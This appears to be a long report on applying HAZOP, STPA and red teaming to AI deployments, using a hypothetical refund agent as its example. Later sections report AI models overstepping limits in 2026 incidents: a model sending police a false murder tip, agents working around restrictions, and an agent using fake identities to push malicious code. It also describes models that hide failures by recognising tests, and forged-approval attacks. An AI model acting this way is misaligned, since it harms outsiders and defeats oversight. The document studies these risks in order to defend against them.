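ChatGPT gave poor results when it was tested on hazard analysis in early 2023. This matters for organisations without hazard analysts, which might otherwise rely on a language model alone because it can fill in a HAZOP worksheet in minutes. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water. They judged its answers word by word. They found that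 64% of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still a very simple system.

Diemert and Weber wanted the model to assist an analyst rather than replace one, and by that standard their results were better than the figures suggest. They found that reading the model's reasoning made them think critically and led to further insights, even when the reasoning was wrong.

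*Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) examined 18 commercial products and found that only two used AI. One used a language model to retrieve relevant incidents, suggest questions and fill in a draft table. Its users complained that it invented content, and it was less accurate when the task differed from the examples provided. The other relied on a model of how equipment works and still needed experienced people to interpret complex scenarios.

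In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of a process plant and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards they listed were also mostly procedures. An organisation with no specialist might not notice these problems, because its staff would probably judge the worksheet by how professional it looked.

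The models included GPT-4o, and those of late 2026 are far stronger, so the error rates are out of date. The same applies to *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), in which ChatGPT and Gemini carried out an STPA and another systems-based analysis on their own. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. Failing to follow up is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

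### Adding experts to the model

Most recent projects keep people in charge and use the model to write drafts. They differ in what they compare the drafts with, which affects how much their results can show.

Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT assess the risks of motorised gates, driverless transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses, and compared the results with published case studies. After an expert gave feedback and the model revised its work, the results agreed completely with the published ones in all four cases. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious signals. Similarly, if an expert corrects a model until its answer is right, the final agreement mainly shows that the expert knew the answer. However, ChatGPT also suggested some additional scenarios, which is better evidence that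 it contributed something.

In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a series of prompts and worked examples to produce a HAZOP of a portable system for making drinking water. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Such a review is a good test of accuracy, because an expert can recognise a false entry, but a weaker test of coverage, because an expert may not notice what is missing from a long, plausible list. Having a second team identify hazards without seeing the list would test coverage better.

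Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, made a comparison of that kind. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes the institute's tool. A safety engineer writes a short description of the system, and a language model derives a list of what the system should do. The engineer corrects this list before the model proposes any hazards, then removes duplicate and irrelevant proposals. A conference abstract with the same title reports a trial on a limited manufacturing case in which people and machines work together. The tool produced better hazards than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than the one experts produced without it.

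The first checkpoint corresponds to agreeing on the design intent in a HAZOP. Staff without safety training could handle it, since an employee can see at once that the model has misunderstood, for example, the returns policy. The later checkpoints require someone who can tell credible hazards from implausible ones and notice gaps in the analysis.

### Untrained developers with a model

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose that a language model guide software developers with little safety training through a modified STPA. They think this could make such analysis routine among developers, most of whom now skip it because it takes too much time and expertise. They tried it with GPT-4o on an everyday product, an assistant that recommends hiking trails.

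With the model's help, Hong and colleagues listed 20 groups with an interest in the assistant, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They identified 145 possible losses for these groups and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. Generating the hazards from the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising. One was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without such an analysis.

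The example included no comparison with developers who worked alone or with safety engineers, so it can't show how good the 50 hazards were. Some look weak. One, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard, and an untrained developer might not correct the model's mistake.

The example also shows how the work shifts from finding hazards to choosing among them. To illustrate the method, Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. A company with limited time would also have to choose, and it would be a mistake to put personalisation ahead of dangerous trails. The researchers warn that untrained developers may do a more superficial analysis, and suggest that safety experts could cover more projects by joining only where they are most needed.

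The model also helped the developers question a safeguard they had planned, a dashboard for monitoring the assistant. Going through STPA's questions, they realised that nobody was assigned to check the dashboard regularly and that an operator might start to ignore its alerts. They then proposed automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a monthly check-in with the operator. A model that keeps generating such questions does part of a facilitator's job, though no published experiment compares it with a human facilitator.

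### Why the people should go first

Whether people look for hazards before or after seeing an AI's draft may matter as much as the quality of the model. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from an AI's draft find less than they would have found alone. The draft defines what kinds of hazard seem relevant. Reviewers then spend most of their time checking its entries, and they doubt any hazard of their own that the AI did not list. Managers who have watched the AI finish in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

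In Siddique's theory these effects multiply. Suppose a team working alone would find 60% of a deployment's hazards, a model would find 50%, and their omissions are independent. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). If the team sees the model's draft first, and three of the effects each reduce the team's ability to find hazards by a fifth, the team's own share falls to 31% (0.6 × 0.8³) and the combined total to 65%. That is still better than the model's 50%, so the team might never notice the loss.

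These percentages are invented, and Siddique's theory also relies on estimates, including one that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking. Some of the supporting evidence comes from other fields, such as an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

Ready-made lists may have a similar effect when a person writes them. In the radiotherapy study *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator listed 34 ways lung treatment could fail and sent them to the team for scoring. At its meeting, the team removed two and added four. The list may have been nearly complete already, but two groups in London that started without a list produced lists that were mostly different from each other. A team that receives 34 entries may assume that most of the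 work is done.

Siddique describes two arrangements that avoid most of the problem. In the first, the people and the model work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results. In the second, the people finish their own list and then ask the model what they missed. The second is easier for a small organisation because it needs only one extra meeting. Team members may still hesitate to keep a hazard that the model rates as unlikely, so the facilitator should require a reason for every deletion.

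### When the reviewer resembles the agent

A model that reviews a deployment built on a language model may share that system's weaknesses. If the refund agent treats a casual mention of a burn as unimportant, a closely related model may not list that mention as a hazard. None of the experiments on AI-assisted analysis tested this directly, but three other studies make it plausible.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* had hazard-analysis software examine its own design, then counted how many of the paper's safety principles the analysis covered. A pair of strong models covered 18 of the 21 principles about the content of an analysis and all eight about the system around the model, such as keeping logs and recording which model version was in use. A weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The counts are approximate because they relied on matching words, but the weaker models did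 worst on the system around the model, where a guideword study is supposed to help most.

Using several models may not solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models from different developers 60 scenarios based on sensor readings. The models were nearly perfect when a single reading exceeded its limit, but all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was within its limit. The copied sentence that could defraud the refund agent follows the same pattern, because each claim stays below the limit. Agreement among five models that there was no problem would have been falsely reassuring.

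Models can also share a bias in how severely they rate risks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated 18 cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10, and on average their ratings were 1.66 points lower than those of human experts. The experts may have overestimated the risks, but if the models underestimated them, averaging the models' ratings would not have corrected the error.

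The retailer can reduce the risk by choosing a reviewing model from a different developer than its agent's, and by keeping people on the team who know the work. Some hazards also depend on facts that someone has to supply to any model. For example, the software diagram doesn't show that the queue is unstaffed on Saturdays. The model can generate a question about who answers the queue, and a customer service employee can supply the answer.

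## How guideword studies fail, and what AI adds

Chemical companies have used HAZOP long enough to know many of the ways it fails. Some teams run the study badly or leave out part of the system's life cycle, and even a careful team can reach the limits of the method. A company that uses HAZOP for an AI deployment faces these problems and others that are rare in chemical plants.

Most of the documented cases come from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The CSB writes about "process hazard analysis", an American umbrella term for HAZOP, what-if analysis, FMEA and similar methods, so its cases don't all involve guidewords.

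### Badly run studies

Feltoe thinks most failures in how a HAZOP is conducted are infrequent, but says that teams commonly have too little time or hold no proper design review beforehand. A team uses a design review to check whether a design will work and a HAZOP to look for ways to break it, and Feltoe doubts that it can do both at once. If the design is unfinished, the team spends the HAZOP completing it and has to guess how the plant will operate.

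The cause is often a fixed date. In New Zealand's dairy industry, the milk starts flowing in September whether or not a new plant is ready. A retailer that wants its refund agent live before Christmas may convene the team before anyone has decided whether the agent can cancel orders. Feltoe would postpone the study, or else state its limitations in the final report. If time is short, the leader should study the most important parts properly and list the rest as not done. The list can also include subjects that don't fit the method, such as patient understanding at the London clinic.

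Tired teams stop responding and think less imaginatively. Feltoe suggests working from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., with a break after the first 90 minutes and then every hour. The order of the nodes matters too. The refund agent's handover to staff is the last node, so a tired team would reach it at the end of the day, although the most serious injuries to customers could arise there. The leader could schedule this node for the second morning.

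A weak facilitator may let the team dismiss a hazard it has already found. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), Mark Kaszniak of the CSB writes that companies' misuse of these methods leaves hazards undetected or unappreciated. The 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in West Virginia involved an unappreciated hazard. According to *Some GREAT PHA Observations from one of the best in the business*, a SAFTENG blog post listing the CSB's criticisms, the team treated a high concentration of the pesticide methomyl as an operational issue rather than a safety concern. The design information stated that the pressure relief system could not prevent a catastrophic failure if the concentration was too high.

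An AI team can make the same mistake by calling a deviation a quality problem. If the refund agent's summaries leave out details, the team may expect only annoyance, but a missing detail could be that someone was burned. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) records that after the Bayer accident, the agency asked the company to validate every assumption in its hazard analyses and to train all facilitators before assigning them to a team. At the retailer, the facilitator could ask for evidence whenever someone says a consequence is minor or a safeguard works.

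Designers can also shut down the discussion by answering every deviation with "that can't happen". A developer on an AI team can do the same by pointing out that the agent's instructions forbid the behaviour. Feltoe opens a study by saying that the team will assume the design works perfectly and then try to break it. He also wants designers to imagine that the safeguards have failed, and to assess them only after the team has identified the hazards.

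The people who run the system may be missing from the study. In *PHAs*, a list of ten common oversights published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Miller and Lakhani (2025) would rather postpone a session than hold it without operators. An operator on call is a poor substitute because, as Feltoe points out, they can answer only the questions that someone else thinks to ask. If the retailer's study team calls customer service staff only when it is stuck, nobody may ask about the weekend queue.

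### Box-ticking and unfinished actions

In 2010 a heat exchanger ruptured at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven people. Staff were starting up a group of exchangers after cleaning, a job that routinely caused leaks. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) quotes the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's finding that reviewers in 2006 had identified start-up as non-routine work but noted that existing procedures covered it adequately. Tew and Bridges consider such a note the same as no analysis, because nobody had examined what would happen if workers didn't follow the procedures.

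An entry such as "The supplier has evaluated the model" could have the same effect on an AI worksheet. To be useful, the entry should state which version the supplier tested, on what tasks and with what result.

Primatech's *HAZOP Practices to Avoid* describes another form of box-ticking, in which a team picks deviations from a standard list instead of working them out from the design intent. This advice conflicts somewhat with that of Bridges and Massello, who save time by filling in standard deviations beforehand. A retailer studying its second AI agent could write the new design intent first and use the first agent's worksheet only at the end, as a reminder.

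Even a good hazard analysis won't prevent an accident if nobody acts on it. ISHN's news report *CSB* quotes the lead investigator of the 2015 explosion at an ExxonMobil refinery as saying that two hazard analyses had considered a combustible mixture igniting in the equipment that exploded. The refinery had no effective safeguards against it. A coverage score would have counted that hazard as a success because the analyses had identified it.

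Marking an action complete doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose the retailer's web manager deletes last year's returns policy from the search index and records the action as done, but a nightly backup restores the page. The manager should close the action only after the agent correctly answers a question whose answer differs between the old and new policies, and should repeat the check a few days later.

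Managers may decline a recommendation, but Miller and Lakhani want them to give a valid reason in writing. US guidance allows four reasons: the analysis contains factual errors, the measure isn't needed to protect workers, another measure protects them well enough, or the recommendation is infeasible. An AI company could adopt the same rule but have it cover customers and other affected people as well as workers. Feltoe also suggests requiring a senior manager to sign off the HAZOP report before operation begins.

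### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

Tew and Bridges estimate that most hazard analyses address less than 10% of the hazards that arise during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. This is a consultancy's rough estimate. Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, say that common approaches find 5–10% of these scenarios, but also suggest that analyses miss perhaps 70%, which would mean they find 30%.

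There is better evidence that these periods are dangerous. Of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 that Bridges and Marshall cite, 69% happened during non-routine operation. Most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less. If 70% of accidents happen in 5% of the time, the accident rate in that time is about 44 times the rate during normal running:

(0.70 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 44

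Bridges and Marshall explain that operators have less practice at non-routine work and must make more decisions themselves. They also have fewer working safeguards, because some don't function fully during such work and others are bypassed. In 1993, a lead operator and two very inexperienced helpers were lighting a heater at Ashland Oil's refinery in Kentucky after a two-week shutdown. They bypassed safety features and didn't check the heater for gas. The heater exploded and killed one employee. The refinery's hazard analysis had covered only normal operation.

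The 2013 explosion at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, shows how a sensible modification can create a hazard of this kind. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) explains that two heat exchangers originally ran together. In 2001 the company added valves so one could run while staff cleaned the other or kept it on standby. In some positions, the valves also cut the idle exchanger off from its pressure relief valve. On June 13, 2013, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the hot-water valves to an exchanger that had been idle for 16 months. The heat expanded the liquid propane trapped inside, and the exchanger exploded about three minutes later. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

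Williams had not analysed the hazards of that day's work or written a procedure for it. The CSB said in announcing its findings that the company had also failed to "effectively complete" an earlier recommendation meant to protect the exchanger.

A backup language model could create a similar problem. Suppose the retailer sets one up but connects the software that inserts approved refund amounts only to the main model. When the main model goes down months later, the backup answers customers without that safeguard, and nobody notices because the service appears to have recovered.

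The table lists other non-routine periods that the retailer should study.

| In a chemical plant | In the AI deployment | Possible hazard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up after maintenance | A new model version goes live | The new model interprets an old instruction differently | Rerun the tests on the full deployment |
| Return to an earlier set-up | Rollback to the previous model | The rollback also restores last month's returns policy | Store the model and the policy separately |
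| Emergency operation | The payment system is down | The agent repeats each refund command, and all the copies go through later | Give each refund a number that the payment system accepts only once |
| Work on running equipment | Staff edit the policy while customers are chatting | One reply combines old and new rules | Publish the whole policy in a single step |
| Shutdown | The retailer withdraws the agent | Customers never receive refunds the agent had promised | Transfer open cases to staff first |

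Each of these periods needs its own study of the procedure, like the one for the retailer's policy change. Tew and Bridges find that two questions are normally enough for each step: what if someone skips it, and what if someone performs it wrongly? A rollback might have five steps: pause new conversations, switch models, restore the matching instructions, run the tests, and reopen the service. Two questions per step make ten deviations, which take 50 minutes at five minutes each. Contra Costa County, California, requires such studies of its large chemical sites and refineries. Auditors there also check whether the company considered steps out of sequence and whether enough people would be available to do the work, and this staffing check would be useful for a rollback at three in the morning.

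Teams also have to decide when to repeat the main study. An AI deployment may never have a frozen design, because the supplier updates the model and staff keep editing instructions and adding tools. Wu and Lind recommend periodic reviews to catch "creeping change", meaning small modifications that add up. Miller and Lakhani suggest recording each change's reference number in the hazard analysis, so that a later team can see which rows the change affected. Software teams already number their changes, so this would take little extra work.

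### Limits of the method

In 2015 Paul Baybutt published a critique of HAZOP in a process-safety journal. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarises it and concludes that HAZOP could in theory identify hazards thoroughly but is unlikely to do so in practice. One weakness is that the method's apparent structure can give a team a false sense of security.

Baybutt's list also includes multiple, compound and repeated deviations. The Bayer explosion involved several problems at once. Operators were dealing with a series of equipment faults during start-up, and the CSB's lead investigator said these distractions contributed to a missed step in preparing the vessel where the runaway reaction took place.

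Teams often dismiss such combinations as "double jeopardy", meaning that two independent failures are too unlikely to happen together. Miller and Lakhani object that past catastrophes rarely had a single cause. The assumption of independence is particularly doubtful for AI. Suppose the refund agent and the model that screens its replies each fail in 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. If the two models share a weakness that makes them fail in mostly the same cases, both could fail in nearly one case in 100. Miller and Lakhani recommend assuming that the serious consequence has happened and asking what would detect or limit it. For example, the retailer's team could assume that the agent has sent $50,000 to the wrong customers and ask who would find out first.

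Repetition can make a small deviation serious. A pressure vessel may survive one exposure to 1.3 times its maximum allowed pressure, but repeated exposures can crack the metal. Similarly, one undeserved $40 refund is a minor loss, but a thousand of them cost $40,000. A column for how often each deviation could recur would prompt the team to consider repetition.

Baybutt also criticises guidewords as limited and HAZOP as difficult to use for some kinds of hazard, such as chemicals that react unexpectedly, as they did at Moerdijk. An instruction and a model can also combine badly. "Always apologise and put things right" may produce polite replies from one model and unauthorised promises from its successor. The team can't learn this from the guidewords, so it needs to test the instruction and model together.

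The guidewords also do not show how a deviation might come about. The Anacortes heat exchanger ruptured because hydrogen had damaged its steel over many years. A team could easily have written "exchanger ruptures" without identifying that cause. Tesoro had used the industry's published curves to predict such damage, but the CSB found the curves unreliable because the historical data behind them might not reflect actual operating conditions. AI teams rely on published benchmarks in much the same way, although the benchmark tasks may not resemble their own customers' conversations.

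Wu and Lind observe that knowing how a process works is different from knowing how it can fail. The developer who connected the refund agent to the order database may know little about how language models misread instructions. The team can invite someone who does, or consult a list of known AI failures, such as Chambers's, when it fills in the causes column. Feltoe's method of considering the effects of failures before applying guidewords may also help beginners, because it lets the leader ask more direct questions.

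### Does a language model have a design intent?

The deepest objection to using HAZOP on AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A HAZOP team finds deviations by comparing what could happen with a stated design intent.
2. A general-purpose model has no design intent precise enough for this comparison.
3. A HAZOP team therefore can't enumerate the model's deviations.

The first premise is true by definition. Primatech's account of design intent covers operating limits, the node's environment, and the actions of people who interact with the node. Even in Menon and Rainer's version, the team has to state what the user expects.

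In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* (2026), Steven Byrnes makes a strong case for something like the second premise. He is a physicist who worked at an engineering company where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a solar probe. He now researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what people can. He writes that in high-reliability engineering, the team knows exactly what a device should do in every situation the team cares about. For instance, a sensor must deliver a measurement at fixed intervals, within stated limits of error.

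Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud-computing business in 1994, because nobody had yet thought of one. Such an AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had specified.

This argument is about AGI, and current models are easier to specify. One reader who broadly agreed with Byrnes commented that AI companies already write a "giant spec" for assistants such as ChatGPT, covering requests for medical advice or help with a bioweapon. These documents weaken the second premise. But when a spec requires an assistant to be helpful without being reckless, a HAZOP team applying MORE to "helpfulness" still has no figure at which the deviation begins.

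The conclusion also goes too far if it means the team can't list any deviations. People who can't say what a model should do can often still say what it must never do. Byrnes rejects a similar reply for AGI, because a capable system that obeyed only the letter of a list of prohibitions would find loopholes, however long the list. If engineers could make it obey the spirit, "don't do bad things" would be enough. A refund agent is different, because the payment system can enforce a limit whether or not the agent understands the reason for it.

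### Testing the reply on two deployments

A better reply is that a deployment can have a precise design intent even when its model does not. The retailer buys a model that can write poetry and computer code, but gives it one job. This reply should work better for a narrow job like the refund agent's than for an open-ended assistant. Suppose an assistant has access to a user's email, calendar, files and bank card, and the user asks it to organise a move to another city.

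| What the team needs to know | Refund agent | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What is the correct result? | One refund, for the right item and amount | A move the user is happy with, although the user may not yet know what that requires |
| When is an action late? | More than five minutes after the decision | It depends on whether the assistant is booking a van or answering a landlord |
| What may it spend? | $100 per order | $50 without the user's confirmation |
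| When must a person decide? | In three stated situations | Before any payment above the limit and before it signs a contract |
| What must happen when someone stops it? | It hands over its open cases | It cancels every pending action and lists those it has completed |

The reply works for the refund agent, since the team can recognise a deviation in every row, but it works only partly for the assistant. The designers can set precise rules for spending, confirmation and stopping, and a HAZOP team can examine each of them with deviations such as NO confirmation, LATE stopping and PART OF the list of completed actions. But the first two rows have no fixed answer. If the assistant ends the lease on the old flat a week before the new one is ready, the team could call this a deviation only if it had already thought of leases. The next user may ask for help with a divorce or a tax return, and the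 team can't write a design intent for every such task.

HAZOP can therefore cover the limits around an open-ended assistant, but only a small part of what the assistant does within them. A team could supplement HAZOP with SWIFT questions about sample tasks, or start from losses, as in STPA. The team could also recommend a narrower product, such as an assistant that drafts letters to the landlord but can't send them.

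Even the refund agent isn't completely specified, because its model has abilities that the retailer never wanted. A customer might persuade it to give medical advice about a burn, for example. The team can use the guideword AS WELL AS to cover "anything other than refunds", but it can't list every subject. Limits on the agent's tools keep most of these abilities from doing damage, although the agent can still say something harmful. Leveson's objection also applies to both products, since a precise design intent can be wrong.

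The reply fails for an AGI that runs a company, because its job would be as open-ended as its abilities. Byrnes still thinks rigorous specifications and tests are a bare minimum, since an AGI able to act freely in the world must work the first time. The specification would presumably describe the AGI's motivation or disposition instead of its individual actions. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification, and thinks the field is nowhere close to knowing.

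Joe Rogero, who assessed risks at ExxonMobil before turning to AI, draws a similar line. His essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) appears in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents authors' personal views. Rogero writes that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI. He considers nearer-term risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, an unprecedented challenge for assessors but doesn't say the methods fail there.

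Rogero's reason is that industrial engineers usually have years of historical data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. The lack of data matters most for estimating how likely an accident is, which a HAZOP team doesn't have to do. But the team does have to explain how each deviation could arise, so the lack of causal models is a more serious problem. That problem affects the refund agent too, but the retailer can often limit the damage without knowing why the model made a mistake.

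### Deliberate attackers

HAZOP teams normally look for accidents. They may ask what happens if a valve closes in error, and be somewhat reassured that an alarm would still sound. But an attacker who has taken over the plant's computers could close the valve, silence the alarm and show the operators normal readings. A team would dismiss these as double jeopardy if they were independent failures, but one attacker can cause them all together.

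Cyber HAZOP adapts the method to such attacks. The team usually keeps the nodes and deviations of an ordinary study but also asks whether someone could cause each deviation on purpose through the computer system, and whether the same access could defeat the safeguards. If both are possible, the team looks for a safeguard that the attacker can't reach, such as a mechanical relief valve. A security specialist joins the meeting, and the team considers an attacker's access, skill and motive, because equipment failure rates don't predict deliberate acts.

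These questions change the assessment of a forged manager approval sent to the refund agent. The retailer's instructions tell the agent to ignore such messages, and a second model checks its replies. Both safeguards depend on a language model reading text that the attacker may have written, so one well-chosen message could defeat both. The payment system's $100 limit doesn't depend on reading the message, which makes it the closest equivalent to a relief valve. But the limit applies to each order, and an attacker could place hundreds, so the retailer also needs a limit on total refunds per day, with a person to approve any increase.

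Some people who bypass safeguards mean no harm. The CSB recommended that Bayer examine, among other things, the risk that someone would intentionally bypass a safeguard. At the retailer, a supervisor might share a password so that colleagues can approve large refunds more quickly. The team can find such workarounds by asking who would benefit from bypassing each safeguard, including honest but overworked staff.

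Cyber HAZOP still depends on what its participants know about attacks. They can use it to identify which safeguards a forged approval would have to defeat, but not which wording would succeed.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Rogero borrows a distinction from reliability engineering between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre almost at once, but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open for months before someone has to close it in an emergency. Evident failures at least give engineers a chance to learn and make repairs.

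AI developers sometimes set traps, such as a simulated situation in which a model would benefit from deceiving its trainers. If the model misbehaves, the failure is evident. Rogero warns that training the model to pass such tests may also teach it to recognise them or to deceive more skilfully. The training can therefore turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

This could distort a launch decision. Suppose, using invented rates, that the refund agent acts improperly in 1% of real conversations but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured failure rate would then be 0.1%, and the retailer would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 test conversations (0.999³⁰⁰). If the agent behaved the same way in tests as in use, that chance would be 5%, although the same number of customers would be affected.

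A HAZOP team used to thinking about accidents is unlikely to raise the possibility that an AI system behaves better when it is being tested, because a pump doesn't behave better when an inspector is watching. The team can express this problem with guidewords if it makes "the match between tests and real use" an attribute and applies NO or PART OF to it. But this deviation would weaken many rows of the worksheet at once, because the team would have to reconsider every row that lists a successful test as evidence that a safeguard works.

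Engineers check valves for hidden failures by operating them at intervals. That method doesn't transfer directly, since the agent might recognise a scheduled check as another test. The retailer can instead have staff read a random sample of real conversations after launch and compare the failure rate with the one from testing. It can also build test conversations from real customers' messages, with personal details removed, so that the tests are harder to distinguish from ordinary use. For the most serious deviations, it should prefer safeguards that work however the model behaves, such as a spending limit in the payment system.

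## Guidewords and red teaming on the same deployments

None of the studies described so far had both a guideword team and an independent red team assess the same AI deployment and compared what they found. The closest is the work on the WATonoBus shuttle, but the same researchers did both the analysis and the simulated tests, and they derived the tests from the analysis. A comparison therefore has to be based on what each method can establish and how each would have dealt with past incidents.

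### What each method can establish

If a red team gets the refund agent to pay out on a forged approval, it has a transcript showing that this can happen. A worksheet row about forged approvals is easier to dismiss, because a manager can reply that the model is too good to be fooled, and the team that wrote it can't prove otherwise from a diagram.

Some rows, though, are as well supported as a transcript. Anyone can check the rota to confirm that nobody staffs the queue at weekends, or the payment system to confirm that no limit applies to total refunds per day. A guideword team can therefore prove that a safeguard is missing, but it can't measure how often the retailer would need it. Red teaming can measure how often the agent misbehaves in the situations tested, without proving that it behaves well in others.

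| | Guideword study | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | When a draft description of the deployment exists | When the model runs, and preferably the whole product |
| Effort for the refund agent | About 60 person-hours for a team of six | A few hours to several thousand, depending on how many behaviours it tests and how rare the failures are |
| Repeating it | A new team usually produces a different list | The same tests can run after every change, but new testers find different failures |
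| Usual next step | Add a safeguard, answer a question or run a test | Fix a behaviour and retest |
| Harm the exercise could do | Very little | Serious, if the agent can reach real people or systems |

Guideword analysis can start at the design stage, when some problems are easier to fix. If the team notices then that one permission covers both refunds and cancellations, a developer can split it before anyone builds on it. If a red team discovers a cancelled order the week before launch, the developer may have to settle for adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, which the model may not always follow. Red teaming has the advantage after launch, because the retailer can rerun saved tests overnight whenever the supplier updates the model, while the six people on the guideword team won't meet that often.

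The last row of the table matters more than it would have seemed to a year ago, because in 2026 several tests of AI agents affected people who were not involved in the tests.

### A false tip to the police

Suokas and Pyy took past accidents and judged which contributors each method would have identified. Analysts can do roughly the same with three sets of AI incidents from 2026. These incidents arose in tests and internal use, so they are only indirect evidence about product launches. But an agent under test also has tools, permissions and people responsible for it, and a guideword team can study that setup like any other deployment.

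On July 18 Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form to say it might know something about a killing. The tip was listed as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

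Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with three other kinds of action: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and attributes most cases to "persistence", meaning the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

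A guideword team could have raised the false tip by applying AS WELL AS to the model's actions and asking whether it might send something to the site's owner as well as practising. Whether the team saw this as a deviation would depend on how it had written the design intent. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A team that used this list as the design intent might have found no deviation, but the deviation is obvious if the intent is "practise without affecting anyone outside the company".

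The team would then ask what safeguard stops a completed form from reaching a real recipient, and who would notice if a form got through. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Applying the guideword LATE to detection would identify this problem directly.

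A workshop could not have predicted that the model would invent a witness's recollection. Participants might have imagined a junk enquiry to a shop. Applying OTHER THAN to the type of site could have led them to consider emergency services, but only a test could show what the model would write there. Outsiders still do not know how often such incidents occur. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected.

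Several of Anthropic's remedies are the kind a guideword team would recommend. It moved some public evaluations to offline versions, restricted what its web tools can do and switched off live internet access for internal evaluations. It also built software to detect and block such actions. The software blocked every case in the report but could perform worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Internet access left on

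The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month while running a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

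The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Its report explains what contributed to the incident, so each contributor can be scored roughly as Suokas and Pyy would have scored it.

| Contributor | Deviation or question that might raise it | Would a guideword team have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could use the internet for more than downloading tools | AS WELL AS, applied to the use of the connection | Probably |
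| Nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened | What would detect this? | Probably |
| In some runs, a faulty task description made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed | PART OF, applied to the description | Probably, though perhaps not the effect on the agent |
| AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough | LATE, applied to the review of the decision | Only if the team treated the review as a node |
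| No instruction told agents to leave outsiders alone | NO, applied to the instruction | Perhaps, but AISI had not thought it clearly necessary |
| The agent persisted and turned to deception | OTHER THAN, applied to the route to the goal | Only in general terms |

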